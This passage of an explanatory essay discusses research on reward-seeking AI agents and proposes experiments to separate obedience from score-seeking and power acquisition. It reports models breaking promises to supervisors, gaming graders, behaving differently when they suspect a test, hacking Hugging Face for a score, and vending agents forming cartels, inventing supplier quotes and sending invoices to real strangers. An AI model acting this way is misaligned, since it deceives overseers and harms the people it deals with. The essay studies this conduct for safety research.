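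A reward-seeker and an obedient model act alike as long as the grader rewards what the user asked for. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs and compared the code each copy wrote. One copy learned that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another, and the other copy learned the reverse. In both cases, an obedient model should use the style it believes users prefer, and a reward-seeker should use the style it believes the grader prefers.

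The researchers taught the model what each party preferred by training it on artificial memos, news articles and papers, about 4,600 for each party's preference. They avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, though this would have been easier, because a capable model might have recognised the test. The preferences were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so that the model had no other reason to choose one over the other. The researchers also tried the method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

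Højmark and colleagues then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
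|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards completion rather than honesty roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking the promise and multiplied the late copy's by about 68. Across 14 programming evaluations, the model also increasingly sided with the grader on coding style, while its choices between other parties changed comparatively little.

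This resembles what the vending agents did, since a model broke its promise to get a better result. But no money was involved, so a desire for money can't explain the behaviour. The late copy was also the more honest of the two when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model can therefore pursue a task ruthlessly without any interest in resources.

The result has limits. The copies of o3 had not been through the safety training that a public model gets, and Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model may do in some situations and not others. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the LessWrong user vigji (2026) tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, and didn't find the effect. So reinforcement learning does not always produce the effect, or at least not strongly enough for this method to detect.

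Two of the vending models show signs of a habit of pursuing scores. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that early snapshots of Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. In Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. When Anthropic weakened the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

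A model that cheats on programming tests isn't necessarily a ruthless trader. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluation group METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model tested with the same scaffold. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol broke far fewer agreements in the Arena than Claude Opus 5 did, and it behaved well in Bottleneck Labs' 72-hour business test.

### Why training might spread a score habit

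A model can pick up a trait that nobody meant to teach it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how traits spread in a population. In its simplest form:

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is the trait, w is the weight that training gives to each attempt, and Cov is their covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to get more weight. Suppose a model bluffs in 20 of 100 practice negotiations. Bluffing earns 12 points on average, honesty earns 10, and training weights each attempt by its points. The covariance is 0.32 and the average weight is 10.4, so the share of bluffing rises by about three percentage points, to 23%, even if nobody rewards bluffing itself. But if the model never bluffs in practice, the share stays at zero, and the simulations in *Trait Hitchhiking in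 LLM Post-Training* show the same thing.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) develops a way to measure the pressures that make traits more common during training. Its framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward, over narrower ones.

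Suppose, for illustration, that a training run has room for 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind can be practised 1,000 times if there are ten kinds, but only ten times if there are 1,000. Asking what the grader will reward is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post with a simpler model of the same problem, states the assumptions this depends on. Thinking about the reward must give the AI an advantage on average, and it must carry over from one task to another at least as well as ordinary skills do. Under those assumptions, even a very rare habit of reward-seeking can become dominant if the training is varied enough. The post warns against taking the details too seriously and proposes experiments to test them. Vending-Bench can't test them because it compares finished models that differ in much more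 than the variety of their training.

Anthropic presumably never rewarded a model for forming a cartel, but training could still be to blame if it gave models a habit of pursuing high scores. Meinke points to an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in pursuit of a high score. Training had surely not rewarded that particular act, but models that had learned to seek reward could still do it. A vending agent could come to form a cartel in the same way.

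The theory doesn't clearly favour a score habit over instrumental acquisition. *Physics of RL* notes that much of its reasoning would apply equally to power-seeking if gathering power helped on enough of the training tasks. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use also covers both models that seek approval as an end in itself and models that seek it for a further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Their test can't distinguish between the two because both follow the grader.

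Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to think the first kind is more likely. A model that seeks reward for the sake of a hidden goal must keep checking whether reward still serves that goal. If the answer is always yes during training, the check never changes what the model does and may disappear, leaving a model that just seeks reward. This is a plausible prediction about training, but nobody has confirmed it in the vending models.

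Opus 4.8 did badly in the vending simulations, and Petersson thinks this is because Anthropic had removed some training in business skills. The lies and supply schemes seen in the earlier model disappeared at the same time, so they may have been a side effect of that training. But Anthropic surely changed other things between the two models, and a less skilful agent has fewer chances to cheat.

Vending-Bench can't show whether an agent is following instructions or pursuing a high score, because agents are instructed to pursue the same thing that the benchmark scores. Andon Labs could test this with a small change: telling an agent that the owner wants every supplier treated honestly, while still counting only cash on the leaderboard. An obedient agent would stop inventing quotes, while a reward-seeker would continue if it thought that nobody was checking.

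### The dependent rival

Fable 5's plan to sell stock wholesale to a competitor and then dictate the competitor's prices is the hardest conduct to explain as merely good play. The wholesaling itself was within the task, since the Arena allows agents to trade stock and many real shops also sell to other businesses. Controlling the competitor's prices could also have been very profitable. In the cola example, where each can costs $1 and 20 people a day buy one, a price war left the two agents making $1 a day each. Suppose one becomes the other's only supplier, charges it $1.50 a can and makes it sell at $2.00. If both charge $2.00 and split the customers, the supplier makes $10 a day from its own sales and $5 from its rival's, while the rival makes $5. Both earn more than they did in the price war, and all of the extra profit comes from customers paying higher prices.

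An agent trying only to maximise its balance would therefore have a good reason to want control. The plan still went beyond what a reasonable owner would permit, since dictating a competitor's prices could lead to legal action against a real shop. That makes the plan acquisitive, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 valued control for its own sake.

The timing of such schemes could reveal more. Control is useful until the last day of the year, but its value shrinks as the end approaches. Suppose that it brings in an extra $14 a day, as in the example, and that winning the rival over costs $280 in cheap introductory deals. The scheme pays only if

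14 × days left > 280

so an agent that cares about its final balance should not start one in the last 20 days. If agents kept paying for control after that point, it would suggest that they wanted the control itself. At least one model seems to have thought about the end of the year, since Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 kept notes with names like "endgame_plan".

Fable 5 finished last in the Arena, so its schemes can't have made much money. This doesn't show that it preferred control to profit, because agents often make plans that fail. An agent pursuing profit would have acted the same way if it had overestimated what a dependent rival was worth.

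### Observations that would separate the explanations

The four explanations agree about most of what happened in the simulations, so telling them apart requires situations in which they disagree.

| Observation | Obedience | Score habit | Role | Instrumental acquisition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathers money past a stated target | No | Only if it thinks the extra counts | Likely | Yes, if the extra is useful |
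| Gathers money when the goal is something else | No | Only if money seems to raise the score | Only if the task suggests a trader | Yes, if money helps |
| Keeps money after the task ends | No | Only if it thinks the scoring continues | Possibly | Yes, if it has a further use |
| Acts as ruthlessly towards real people | Yes, if the orders seem to allow it | Yes, if the score seems worth it | Less likely | Yes, if the gain is worth the risk |

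Andon Labs could easily add a target to Vending-Bench by asking for $5,000 and saying that any more counts for nothing. An agent that stopped at $5,200 might only be keeping a margin in case of late refunds, like Bostrom's agent that keeps recounting its paperclips to make sure it has enough. An agent that carried on to $10,000 would be harder to explain this way. In the trading experiment by Arike and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet reliably stopped pursuing profit once it had reached its target, but that model is much older than the ones that formed cartels.

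An experimenter could test what an agent does when money isn't the goal by asking it to make customers happy and giving it a budget that easily covers the job. The agent could sensibly keep a modest reserve, but faking quotes or withholding refunds would be much harder to explain as obedience, since either would make it worse at its task.

The run stops at the end of the simulated year, so the agent never has to give up the money. Andon Labs could test whether it would by adding only a few simulated days. It could announce the final score, tell the agent to transfer the whole balance to the owner, and watch for delays, hidden accounts or excuses. The agent would need somewhere else to put the money, because otherwise its compliance would reveal little about its propensity to keep it.

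Qwen 3.8 and Grok 4.5 behaved similarly towards real people when they sent invoices to strangers, so their conduct can't be excused as play in a game where nobody gets hurt. But Bottleneck Labs had told them to make as much money as they could, so obedience or a habit of maximising scores could still explain what they did.

Deliberately repeating that experiment would be wrong, and models may recognise a staged version as a test. Højmark and colleagues studied how models respond to conflicts between a grader and users, and found cases in which a model recognised the test and chose whatever would look best. For instance, GPT-5.5 thought it was being tested, so it submitted the code that users were supposed to prefer.

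Their training method offers a way round this, and they suggest that it could help to measure other tendencies that a model might hide in an obvious test. For example, one copy of a model that runs a vending business could learn from artificial documents that its emails reach real suppliers, and another copy that a program answers them. Both would then run the same simulated shop, so nobody would lose money. If the copy that believed in real suppliers told far fewer lies, the belief that suppliers are simulated would explain much of the dishonesty, but if both lied equally often, it would explain very little.
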